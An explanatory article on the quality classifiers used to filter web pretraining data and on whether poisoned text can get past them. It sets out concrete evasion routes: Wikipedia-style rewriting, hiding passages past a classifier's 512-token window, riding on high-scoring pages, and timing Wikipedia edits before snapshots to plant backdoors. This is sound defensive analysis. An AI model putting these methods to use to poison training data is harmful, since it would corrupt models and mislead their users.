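# Can poisoned text pass the quality filters used to build language-model training data?

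## How quality filters decide which web pages a model learns from

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Most of that text comes from the open web. Developers rarely have to crawl the web themselves because Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots, has grown since 2007 to more than 250 billion pages (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, *Dolma*, 2024). Much of the archive is useless for training because it consists of menus, spam, lists of keywords, or copies of the same article from dozens of sites. Developers therefore use a curation pipeline, a sequence of steps that turns the raw pages into a training corpus. In most current pipelines, one of the last steps is a quality filter. A small model called a quality classifier scores each page, and the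 filter keeps those whose score passes a threshold.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), a study of which websites are worth crawling, uses "quality" narrowly to mean a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining, with usefulness measured by later scores on benchmark tests. Soldaini and colleagues object to the term altogether because they say such filters select text by "inherently ideological" criteria.

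### One page on its way into a corpus

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give counts for nearly every step of the pipeline that built Dolma 3. Dolma 3 is the pretraining corpus for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Suppose one of the 252.6 billion web documents that enter the pipeline is a hobbyist's article on adjusting bicycle gears.

First a program extracts the article's text from the HTML and discards navigation bars and other boilerplate. Rule-based filters then apply hand-written tests of surface form. A blocklist removes known spam and adult sites. Other rules drop the article if it is very short or very long, has too high a proportion of symbols, repeats itself, or contains stock spam phrases. A language filter drops it unless it looks like English, and a last set of rules examines individual sentences. Together these tests cut the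 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

The next step removes duplicates in three passes. The first removes exact copies, which make up 67% of the remaining documents. The second removes near-copies, which make up 23% of what is left after the first pass, and keeps only the most recent document from each cluster. The third cuts long repeated strings, such as boilerplate footers, out of the surviving documents. About 9.7 billion documents remain. Someone who posts the same standalone text at a thousand addresses should expect about one copy to survive this step.

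Only one document in 26 remains at this point, and no step has tested whether the gear article is informative, coherent or correct. A topic classifier assigns it one of 24 topics, and a quality classifier scores it. The score then determines whether the article is left out of the training data, included once or repeated. The web part of the final training mix draws on 3.15 billion documents, a little over 1% of the starting number.

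### Why developers added learned filters

*CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another very large web corpus, explains the limits of filtering pages by rules. If developers loosen the rules to keep the corpus diverse, more low-quality pages get in. No rule about length or punctuation can detect an incoherent story, an argument that contradicts itself or a passage that breaks off halfway.

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurement of what a learned filter adds. Its testbed keeps the model and training recipe fixed and changes only the data. The main score is an average over 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means a perfect score. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 27.5 when trained on text filtered only by rules and deduplication, and 30.2 when the best learned filter was added. Keeping the pages most prominent in the web's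 link structure instead gave 26.1, which is worse than no extra filter, and asking a language model whether each page would be helpful gave 28.6.

Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality had only limited value for picking out good training text. This fits poorly with the everyday meaning of "quality," but it makes sense because developers choose filters that lead to higher benchmark scores for the models trained on the filtered text. Whether a page is true affects that choice only through its effect on those scores.

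### Classifiers that compare a page with trusted text

The older of the two main methods requires a reference set of documents that the developers trust. They train a binary classifier on these documents, labeled positive, and a sample of ordinary web text, labeled negative. They then score every page by the classifier's confidence that it is positive.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, used logistic regression, a simple linear method, on features computed from each document's words. Their positive examples were Wikipedia, a corpus of books from the web, and WebText, a collection of pages to which Reddit users had linked in posts with at least three points of "karma", the site's tally of votes. The negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl. In place of a hard threshold they ran a lottery. For a page with score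 $s$ between 0 and 1, the program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with shape parameter 9 and kept the page if the number exceeded $1 - s$. With the software function they used, the chance of survival works out as

$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-9}.$$

The filter always keeps a page with a score of 1. It keeps about 42% of pages that score 0.9, fewer than 3% of those that score 0.5, and about one in 500 of those that score 0. Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages and a few unusual ones, and they set the filter's parameter to 9 so that the scores of the kept pages would be distributed like those of WebText.

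To filter web pages for Meta's LLaMA family of language models, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, treated pages that Wikipedia articles cite as examples of trustworthy text. They trained a classifier to distinguish these pages from random ones and discarded every page that it did not classify as similar to the cited pages. A page that Wikipedia did not cite could therefore pass if it resembled those that Wikipedia did. The filtered Common Crawl text supplied 67% of the training mix.

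DCLM's filter moved away from encyclopedias as examples of good text. Li and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on about 400,000 documents, half positive and half negative. FastText is a fast method that averages learned vectors for a document's words and word pairs, then applies a linear rule to the average. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by GPT models, and from high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum ExplainLikeImFive, where people explain things in simple terms. The negative examples were a random sample of web text that had already been through rule-based filtering and deduplication.

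In tests with models of 6.9 billion parameters, training on pages selected by the filter built on OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive gave an average score of 41.0 across 22 tasks, against 35.7 for a filter built on Wikipedia and 37.5 for one built on a mixture that approximated GPT-3's reference set. Stricter filtering also helped, with scores of 41.0 when the filter kept the top 10% of pages, 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. The filter that performed best on benchmarks therefore gives high scores to text that resembles a chatbot's answer or a friendly explanation, which anyone with access to a chatbot can produce.

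### Classifiers that copy a large model's ratings

The second recipe uses ratings from a large language model instead of a reference set. The large model rates a sample of pages, and a small model learns to predict those ratings. The small model needs little enough compute to run on trillions of tokens (words and word fragments). *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) presents the version that others have copied most. The company Hugging Face first built FineWeb, a general corpus of 15 trillion tokens, using rules and deduplication. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a quality classifier rated as educational.

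Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, rated the educational value of 460,000 random FineWeb pages from 0 to 5. The prompt made the model add up the score criterion by criterion, which worked better than asking for a single score. It also told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because the ratings would otherwise have favoured highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

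The classifier that imitates the large model's ratings is much smaller. An embedding model of about 110 million parameters turns a text into a list of numbers, and a linear regression turns those numbers into a rating. The embedding model reads 512 tokens, so a longer article's rating depends on roughly its first 400 words. Penedo and colleagues trained only the regression, on 410,000 of the rated pages. They rounded each rating to a whole number and kept pages at 3 or above. On 50,000 held-out test pages, the classifier's decisions at that threshold reached an F1 score of 82% against the large model's ratings. F1 combines the share of accepted pages that the large model also rated 3 or above with the share of all pages rated 3 or above by the large model that the classifier accepted. The classifier therefore makes some mistakes of its own, in addition to any it copies from the large model.

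A model with 1.7 billion parameters did better on knowledge tests after training on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu than after training on the same amount of plain FineWeb. It scored 37% rather than 33% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 57% rather than 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

### Recent practice

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) found that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers chose mostly different pages from the same Common Crawl snapshot. Of the about 11.4 million pages that at least one of them rated as high quality, both chose 10%.

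The NVIDIA team that made the comparison responded to the disagreement by combining three classifiers. They built two of the FineWeb-Edu type, each using ratings from a different large model, and added DCLM's. Each classifier ranked all documents into 20 equal buckets, and a document's final rank was the highest of its three. To group the buckets into five quality levels, the team continued training a partly trained model on text from each bucket and compared the resulting benchmark scores.

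Two other design choices in Nemotron-CC could help poisoned text get through. Rule-based filters had been removing 18% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly, so the team switched those filters off for high-scoring pages. The team also used a 12-billion-parameter language model to rewrite low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia, which improved average benchmark results. Su and colleagues say they did not check the rewritten text for factual accuracy. Under this design, a page needs a high score from only one of three classifiers, which also exempts it from the rule-based filters, and a false claim on a badly written page may reach the corpus in better prose.

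Dolma 3 returns to a single fastText classifier. Its positive examples are DCLM's two sources plus two large collections of conversations with chatbots, UltraChat and WildChat. What is new is the use of the score. Ettinger and colleagues rank pages only against other pages on the same topic, which in effect sets a separate threshold for each of the 24 topics. They drop the bottom 40% of each topic and give the rest unequal weight. If $x$ is a page's percentile within its topic, the number of times it appears in training follows the curve

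$$f(x) = C\,(x - 0.4)^{p}\, e^{\lambda (x - 0.4)} \quad \text{for } x \ge 0.4,$$

and is zero below that point. The developers choose $C$, $p$ and $\lambda$ for each topic so that the topic supplies its planned number of tokens and no quality bucket appears more than seven times on average. The curve starts at zero and steepens. A page just above the cut may still miss out, while a page near the top may appear several times over. In small trial runs this weighting beat a flat cut at every level they tried.

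When a filter ranks pages within each topic, the score needed to pass is lower for topics whose ordinary pages score badly, so a well-made page on one of those topics easily ranks near the top.

*CuraWeb* (2026) describes a different method, which scores each page separately for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and excludes any page that falls below the threshold on any of them. The safety score does concern content, but none of the four tests whether a page's claims are true.

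| Filter | What a page must do to stay | Share that stays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | win a lottery weighted by its score | about 1.3% of the text by size, deduplication included |
| LLaMA (2023) | resemble pages that Wikipedia cites | no published figure |
| DCLM (2024) | score in the top 10% | 10% of documents |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | get a predicted rating of 3 or more | about 9% of FineWeb's tokens |
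| Nemotron-CC (2024) | rank high with any one of three classifiers | 25% of tokens count as high quality; lower levels stay in the corpus |
| Dolma 3 (2025) | rank above the bottom 40% of its topic | 60% of documents, with unequal weight |
| CuraWeb (2026) | pass four thresholds at once | 68% of documents |

These shares are measured from different starting points. GPT-3's figure, which matches the 98.7% removal rate quoted in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), is measured from raw text, whereas DCLM's 10% and Dolma 3's 60% are measured after rules and deduplication have removed most of the text. The full DCLM pipeline keeps 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%, which is close to GPT-3's figure. The later filters also differ from the earlier ones in a way the shares don't show. A strict cut treats all surviving pages alike, whereas graded levels or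 repetition give higher-scoring pages more influence on the model.

### From accidental junk to deliberate poison

Poison is text that someone places where it may enter training data, to change what the trained model does or says. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two broad aims in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The first is to reach the model's future users by making the model produce particular claims, narratives or recommendations. The second is to damage the model itself, for example by making it comply with harmful requests, or answer with nonsense whenever a certain phrase comes up so that people can't get help on that subject.

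Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase, the trigger, is present. Another method, belief manipulation, makes the model favour a claim or a product in general, without a trigger. Graf and colleagues cite an experiment in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

The imagined attacker has no access to the developer's code, data or model, but can publish on the web and run the filtering tools that developers have released. The classifiers behind DCLM, FineWeb-Edu, Nemotron-CC and Dolma 3 are all public, so the attacker can score a draft, revise it and score it again until it passes. Companies that sell the leading models mostly keep their recipes secret. This makes the method less certain to work against them, though outsiders can't tell how much less.

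None of the filters above was designed with such an author in mind. The negative examples for GPT-3, LLaMA and DCLM were random web pages, and the pages that Llama rated for FineWeb-Edu were random too. Some were surely spam written to fool search engines, but hardly any can have been written to fool the classifiers, which did not yet exist. The classifiers therefore learned how careless, broken or dull pages tend to differ from good ones when nobody is trying to hide the difference.

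There are early signs that the distinction matters in practice. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that reformatting pages in the style of Wikipedia would reverse the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision on about 7% of the documents they tested, admitting pages it would otherwise have excluded. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of tools that website owners use to feed worthless text to AI crawlers, concludes that surface-quality filters cannot be relied on to keep such text out, and that pipelines need to check whether content is correct or where it came from. Developers built quality filters to catch pages that are bad by accident. The next question is how well these filters work against an author who knows which features score well and wants to pass.

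## What a quality score measures and what it cannot detect

The web text for GPT-3, LLaMA and DCLM was filtered with classifiers trained to distinguish trusted documents from ordinary pages. Working out the score that a perfect classifier would give is one way to find out what such a filter can detect.

Let $p_{HQ}(x)$ be the probability of drawing page $x$ from the reference set (HQ stands for "high quality") and $p_{LQ}(x)$ the probability of drawing it from ordinary web text. Suppose a developer mixes equal numbers of documents from the two sources and picks one at random. Before anyone reads it, the chance that it came from the reference set is one half. After reading it, Bayes' rule gives the chance as

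$$q(x) = \frac{\tfrac12\, p_{HQ}(x)}{\tfrac12\, p_{HQ}(x) + \tfrac12\, p_{LQ}(x)} = \frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x) + p_{LQ}(x)}.$$

No classifier can improve on this estimate. Dividing top and bottom by $p_{LQ}(x)$ turns it into

$$q(x) = \frac{r(x)}{r(x) + 1}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{LQ}(x)}.$$

The likelihood ratio $r$ is how many times likelier the page is under the reference set than under ordinary web text. A page equally likely under both gets a score of 0.5, and a page nine times likelier under the reference set gets 0.9. The score $q$ rises whenever $r$ does, so ranking pages by $q$ gives the same order as ranking them by $r$. An unbalanced training sample would shift the scores but leave the order unchanged.

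Ranking pages by this score is different from ranking them by how typical they are of the reference set. Suppose question-and-answer pages make up 8% of the reference set and 4% of the web, while worked chemistry problems make up 3% of the reference set and 0.5% of the web. The question-and-answer pages are more typical of the reference set, but their share of it is only 2 times their share of the web, which gives them a score of 0.67. For the chemistry problems, the ratio is 6 and the score is 0.86. Halving a type of page's share of the web raises its score as much as doubling its share of the reference set.

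### What stricter filtering does to the training text

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of filtering selects text that resembles the reference set. They took web text from RedPajama-V2, a corpus of 32 trillion tokens. Their reference sets included OpenOrca (3 million instructions with answers written by GPT models), KnowledgePile (a million knowledge-heavy documents), DCLM's pairing of OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive, and a collection of mathematical web pages. For each reference set, they trained a classifier, kept the top-scoring fraction $k$ of the web text, and trained language models with 350 million parameters on it. They always kept enough text that no model saw any of it twice, so the models differed only in which pages they learned from.

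Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions, generally rose as $k$ shrank. The exception was the mathematical reference set, where making $k$ too small lowered accuracy, probably because the remaining pages were too specialised.

The team then measured each model's loss on the reference set. Loss measures how badly a model predicts each next token on average, so a model trained on text much like the reference set should have a low loss there. As the filter tightened, the loss first fell and then rose for every reference set the team tried except ARC-Easy itself. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the models trained on the most strictly filtered pages predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages did, but they got more exam questions right.

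The loss serves here as a measure of distance. If a model learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, its loss on the reference set would equal

$$H(D_{HQ}) + \mathrm{KL}(D_{HQ}\,\|\,D_{\text{filtered}}),$$

where the entropy $H$ is the same for every filter and the second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as the filtered text departs from the reference set. A rising loss would then mean that the filter was moving the training text away from its supposed model. Small language models learn their training text only roughly, so the measure is indirect.

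To find where the loss was rising, Nait Saada and colleagues sorted KnowledgePile by the classifier's own score and cut it into ten equal bands. On the top band the loss fell steadily as the filter tightened. On the bottom band it rose sharply, and averaging all ten produced the fall and rise. The likelihood ratio accounts for this. If $\tau$ is the lowest ratio that passes, the distribution of the filtered text is

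$$p_{\text{filtered}}(x) = w(x)\, p_{HQ}(x), \qquad w(x) \propto \frac{\mathbf{1}[r(x) \ge \tau]}{r(x)}.$$

The weight $w$ is zero for every kind of document whose ratio falls below $\tau$, including documents in the reference set that could pass for ordinary web pages. A strict filter therefore discards part of the reference set's own distribution. The discarded part seems to have been less useful. Continued training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's ARC-Easy accuracy, while training on the same number of tokens from the whole of KnowledgePile did not.

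The team tested the common assumption that developers filter only because they lack enough reference text to train on. They used OpenOrca to pick the top 20% of the web corpus, which was large enough to train on directly. They then trained a new classifier with that 20% as its reference set and kept the top 1% by the new score. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%. Because the 20% consisted of filtered web pages, the result shows that a second round of filtering can improve on the first. It is weaker evidence about how filtered text would compare with an unlimited supply of hand-picked text.

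The score also does not behave like a general scale of quality. For comparison, the team built a scale by hand, shuffling the tokens in a chosen share of documents. Models trained on less shuffled text mostly did better, even on the more shuffled text. Models trained on different bands of the classifier's score showed no such order. In one case the classifier rated short pages highly because OpenOrca's documents are short. This bias remained when the team tried changing which OpenOrca examples went into training, and disappeared only when they also matched the lengths of the ordinary pages.

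Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering is valuable mainly because it removes bad data at scale, and that the score is best understood as a way to align training text with benchmarks. A poisoned page therefore need not resemble trusted text such as OpenOrca or Wikipedia if it lacks the features of the noisy pages that make up much of the crawl. Since the negative examples contain almost no deliberate poison, the filter scores such a page like the harmless pages that share its features.

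### Why truth barely affects the score

An ideal classifier would lower a page's score a little for a false claim, provided that such errors are rarer in the reference set than on the ordinary web. Suppose the right date is 50 times as common as the wrong one in the reference set and 20 times as common on the web. Swapping in the wrong date then divides the page's likelihood ratio by 2.5, which lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.78. If the two sources got the date wrong equally often, the score would not change. The classifier also would not help with claims that appear in neither source, such as those about a new product or an obscure person.

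Real classifiers have much less to go on. The documents from which DCLM's filter learned cannot contain more than a sliver of the facts that web pages assert, and its design discards most of what would be needed to check them. It is a fastText classifier, a type introduced in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016). *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) proves that any such classifier with $N$ classes is equivalent to one that stores only $N$ numbers per word. With two classes, only the difference between a word's two numbers affects the result. Each word therefore has a single weight, positive if the word points toward the reference set and negative if it points toward the ordinary web. The score is

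$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\bar{w}}},$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the mean weight of the words on the page.

The following numbers are an illustration and come from no real filter. A 100-word page has a mean word weight of −0.5, so its score is $1/(1 + e^{0.5})$, or 0.38. An editor replaces 40 of its words, typical ones for the page, with words of weight +1.0. The new mean is

$$\frac{60 \times (-0.5) + 40 \times 1.0}{100} = 0.1,$$

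and the score rises to 0.52. The editor then changes a true date to a false one. Even if the false date's weight is lower by half a point, a large gap between two years, the mean falls by 0.005 and the score by about 0.001. The 40 replacements may have left every claim on the page as it was, and they moved the score more than a hundred times as far as the false date did.

Word order has little effect on a quality score. A classifier that uses single words gives "the earth orbits the sun" and "the sun orbits the earth" the same score, because they contain the same words. DCLM's filter also uses pairs of neighbouring words, which helps slightly. The two sentences share three of their four pairs and differ only in "earth orbits" and "sun orbits". To score them differently, the classifier would need to have learned from its training sample that one of those pairs is more typical of ordinary web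 pages than the other.

Educational-value classifiers such as FineWeb-Edu's are trained to predict a large model's ratings, so the likelihood ratio does not describe them. The large model may well detect a wrong date and lower its rating, and the small model could learn some of this from the ratings. But the large model was prompted to rate how educational a page was, and the small model predicts that rating with a linear function of a text embedding. A false page and a true page on the same subject, in the same style, will usually have similar embeddings.

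### When a filter raises the share of poison

Whether a filter helps or hurts depends on how poison fares compared with everything else. Let $N$ be the number of pages before filtering, $m$ the number of poisoned ones, $k$ the fraction of all pages that the filter keeps, and $s$ the survival rate of the poison, meaning the fraction of poisoned pages that it keeps. Poison makes up $m/N$ of the corpus before filtering and $sm/(kN)$ after. The second share divided by the first is the enrichment factor:

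$$\frac{sm/(kN)}{m/N} = \frac{s}{k}.$$

Suppose 10 billion pages include 2,000 poisoned ones, and a filter keeps 10% of all pages but 40% of the poisoned ones. One billion pages remain, 800 of them poisoned. The filter has removed 60% of the poisoned pages, but their share of the data has risen fourfold, from one page in 5 million to one in 1.25 million.

Measured values of $s$ vary widely. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that DCLM's classifier kept 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, one of the tools that feed worthless text to crawlers, and 11.2% of real English pages, so $s = 3.8$. *Winter Soldier* (2025), an experiment in hiding a backdoor in pretraining text, used poisons produced by numerical optimisation, with no attempt to make them look natural. An NVIDIA quality classifier rated all of them low quality, so a filter that dropped low-rated text would have had $s = 0$. Filtering can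 also favour harmless text. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, reports that DCLM's classifier increases the share of leaked exam questions in training data.

Since $s$ cannot exceed 1, the factor is at most $1/k$. A filter that keeps 10% of pages can multiply poison's share by at most 10, and one that keeps 60% can multiply it by at most 1.67. Stricter filters remove more junk, but they can also increase poison's share more if it gets through.

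The share of poisoned documents in a corpus can rise without their number rising. The difference matters because *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which found that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor, also found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. How filtering affects that number depends on how the developer uses the filtered pages.

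If the developer trains once on everything the filter keeps, filtering can't increase the number of poisoned documents used in training. In the example, that number falls from 2,000 to 800. This helps somewhat, even though poisoned documents now make up a larger share of the data.

The result changes if the developer fills a fixed token budget from a larger pool. Suppose the budget covers 500 million pages. A random draw from the unfiltered 10 billion would include 100 poisoned pages on average, while a random draw from the filtered billion would include 400, so the filter moves the expected count from well below 250 to well above it. In general, a budget of $B$ pages contains an average of $mB/N$ poisoned pages without the filter and $smB/(kN)$ with it, so the filter multiplies the expected number by $s/k$. Backdoors are the favourable case for the attacker, however, because the number of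 documents that can attach a behaviour to a rare trigger may be far too small to change what a model says about a subject that millions of other pages discuss.

Large training runs often resemble the fixed-budget case. About 5.8 billion pages pass Dolma 3's quality cut, and the final mix uses little more than half of them. The same applies when a developer adopts a strict filter and then crawls more of the web to replace the lost volume. Dolma 3 also repeats its best-scoring pages, which doesn't change the number of distinct poisoned documents but increases how often the model trains on them. Five copies of one page may have less effect than five different pages.

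### How poison could get past the score

The most direct way to raise $s$ is to imitate the favoured style. A writer can increase the likelihood ratio by adding features that are common in the reference set or removing features that are common on poor web pages, without altering the claim. In an early example, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that Wikipedia-style formatting reversed some of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decisions. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmful examples adapted to a fixed quality scorer can survive the selection of fine-tuning data, the much smaller sets on which developers train a model after pretraining.

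A second route is to add a short passage to a page that already scores well. Quality filters score whole documents, so the passage takes on the page's score. In the toy classifier, a 1,000-word article with a mean weight of +0.3 scores 0.57. If 40 of its words have a weight of −2, the score falls only to 0.55. Comments under news articles and blog posts are the obvious place for such passages, and Graf and colleagues found that replacing real comments with adversarial ones made no significant difference to whether pages survived filtering.

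Poisoned text can also go undetected if it comes after the part of a page that a classifier reads. In divonysus, *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*, Hugging Face confirmed to a user that it had cut long pages to the length the FineWeb-Edu classifier can read. NVIDIA's documentation for its own versions, *stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu*, sets the same 512-token limit. In a 3,000-word article, more than 2,500 words therefore have no influence on the score, although the model trains on them if the article passes. DCLM's fastText classifier does not have this weakness because it averages over the whole document, and rule-based filters still examine the rest of a long page.

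An attacker's remaining option is to tamper with the reference set, which would change the scores of many pages at once. Even a small change could matter. If a phrase occurs on one ordinary page in 100,000 and the attacker gets it into one reference document in 1,000, its likelihood ratio is 100. The weight a real classifier would give such a rare phrase depends on its training settings.

GPT-3's reference set included Wikipedia, and LLaMA's consisted of pages that Wikipedia cites, so anyone who can edit Wikipedia has some access to both. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around this. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes periodic snapshots, which most developers use. The snapshot process copies articles on a predictable schedule, so an edit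 made shortly before an article's turn stays in the snapshot permanently, even if an editor reverts it an hour later.

Carlini and colleagues compared the timing of past snapshots with how long editors had taken to revert changes over 18 months, without making any edits themselves. About a third of reversions took more than an hour. They conservatively estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. The figure was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, and the median was 8.2%. The team acknowledges that rate limits and bans on suspicious accounts would keep a real attacker far below these levels. The study examined getting poison into training text directly, and even a small fraction of its estimate would be enough for that.

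The team told Wikipedia about the problem and suggested two remedies. Copying articles in random order would prevent an attacker from timing an edit. Holding each snapshot back for a day and then applying trusted editors' corrections would remove more bad edits, because the share reverted rises from about 50% after five minutes to 90% after a day. Neither remedy would stop a false statement that editors don't recognise as false.

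No published test appears to have examined whether tampering of this kind would corrupt a quality classifier. The closest evidence concerns safety classifiers, which screen requests to a chatbot. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a small share of poisoned training examples can make a safety classifier misjudge inputs the attacker chooses. Developers who reuse a released quality classifier have some protection, because its weights are fixed and later edits to Wikipedia or Reddit can't change them. However, fixed weights also let an attacker test drafts against the same classifier for years.

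### What spam filters went through

Email providers faced a version of this problem two decades ago and used similar classifiers. For each word in a message, a naive Bayes spam filter takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the results. Like a quality score, the total is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio between two kinds of text, but a high total indicates the bad kind.

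*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter. The spammer knows the filter's weights and incurs a penalty for each change to a message. The spammer makes the changes with the lowest total penalty that get the message through, provided that the penalty is less than the value of delivery. The team simulated this game on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter designed to account for the spammer's best strategy missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When both sides kept adapting, their strategies never stabilized. Words became less useful to the spammer after heavy use, dropped out of use, and then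 became useful again.

The spammer in that simulation knew everything about the filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested what a spammer could do with less knowledge. They trained two types of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers already did that. Adding words that were common in ordinary English text but rare in spam worked much better, and 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either filter without any test messages. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed 30 words or fewer. The only effective remedy they found was frequent retraining on new examples of the attack, which restored both filters to roughly their original accuracy.

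Retraining on reported mistakes is harder for quality filters than for spam filters. People who receive spam recognise and report it, and their reports supply the labels for retraining. Nobody reports a poisoned page that passes a quality filter, because nobody reads the corpus, and its effect on a model may not appear until months later, if anyone notices it at all. Developers also judge quality filters by benchmark scores, which a few hundred poisoned documents would hardly change, so the scores would not reveal the filter's mistake.

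A spammer can learn from a test message within minutes, even when the filter is secret, but someone poisoning a corpus gets no such feedback if the developer keeps the classifier private. Losing a legitimate email is also a serious error for a spam filter, and Dalvi and colleagues penalised it 10 to 1,000 times as heavily as letting spam through. A developer can throw away nine harmless pages out of ten, so quality filters can be much stricter than spam filters, though this raises the possible enrichment factor.

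Dalvi and colleagues assumed that a spammer will not change a message so much that it stops selling the product. An attacker who poisons training data faces the same limit and can improve a page's score only with changes that leave the payload working. A false claim about a company works at least as well in careful prose as in bad prose. A string of gibberish meant to teach a model to produce gibberish has to remain gibberish, so the attacker can only surround it with better text.

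## Experiments that change a document's style and compare its scores

Researchers can measure how much style alone changes a quality score by rewriting a page in a different style, keeping its facts, and running the same classifier on both versions. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did this with 100,000 randomly chosen pages from FineWeb.

They had Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, a large open model, restructure each page in the style of a Wikipedia article. It was instructed to keep every fact, even unimportant ones, along with exact names, dates and places, to add nothing new, and to change the length by at most 10%. Three educational-value classifiers then scored both versions: FineWeb-Edu's own and the two NVIDIA built for Nemotron-CC, NemoCurator Mixtral and NemoCurator Nemotron. All three use the same embedding model.

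| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Gain | Low-scoring pages that reached 3 after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 5% |

The last column covers pages that scored 2 or lower in their original form. For these pages, the paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the body gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and more than 7% for the Mixtral version.

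An average gain of 0.30 on a scale of 0 to 5 is modest, and most pages started too far below the threshold for it to matter. But the 6% of pages that rose above the threshold are a large share for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. If every page on the web switched to this style, the accepted share could grow by more than half. This estimate is rough because it compares pages with tokens, and because the paper doesn't count the pages that rewriting pushed below the threshold. With a stricter threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu still accepted about 1% of the rewritten pages, more than the other two filters did, although its average score had moved least.

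In one published example, a tea reviewer describes making a perfect cup by moving the chocolate chips from the filter into the cup. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scored the review 0.52. A rewritten version, which adds a heading and describes the same cup in the third person, calling the reviewer "a user", scored 2.76, which rounds to 3 and passes. Rewriting raised the score of a blog post inviting readers to reply with a haiku from −0.04 to 1.79, still too low to pass, and slightly lowered the score of a page offering teachers a worksheet on binary code, from 4.17 to 4.15.

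The rewriter did not always follow its instructions. It ended the worksheet page with a new sentence recommending the resource to educators. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors and treat their numbers as approximate.

To see whether the effect depended on topic, they sorted FineWeb pages into 26 topics with an NVIDIA classifier, took 20,000 pages from each, and repeated the test with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Rewritten pages scored higher on average than the originals in all 26 topics. In "Books and Literature", the 25th-percentile score of the rewritten pages was almost as high as the median score of the originals.

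A model with no information about the classifier rewrote each page once. An attacker could choose a subject that already scores well, write ten versions and publish the best, so 6% probably understates what a determined one could do. However, none of these pages contained poison. The closest test with actual poison is in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, where published poison sets and their clean counterparts survived filtering at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other.

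### How much of the higher score a page deserves

Part of the gain in score reflects real improvement, because a rewritten page is often better than the original. *ReScraper* (2026), which describes a system for cleaning web text, found that the system's rewrites stayed close to their sources and were slightly shorter, which is consistent with removing promotional and navigation text.

The large model that rated pages for FineWeb-Edu also had instructions to withhold the higher points from disorganised or incoherent writing, and to award the fourth point partly for "a clear and consistent writing style". A classifier trained on those ratings should therefore give a page a higher score after somebody tidies it. The tea review's score is harder to justify, because tidying cannot make the review useful in a primary school.

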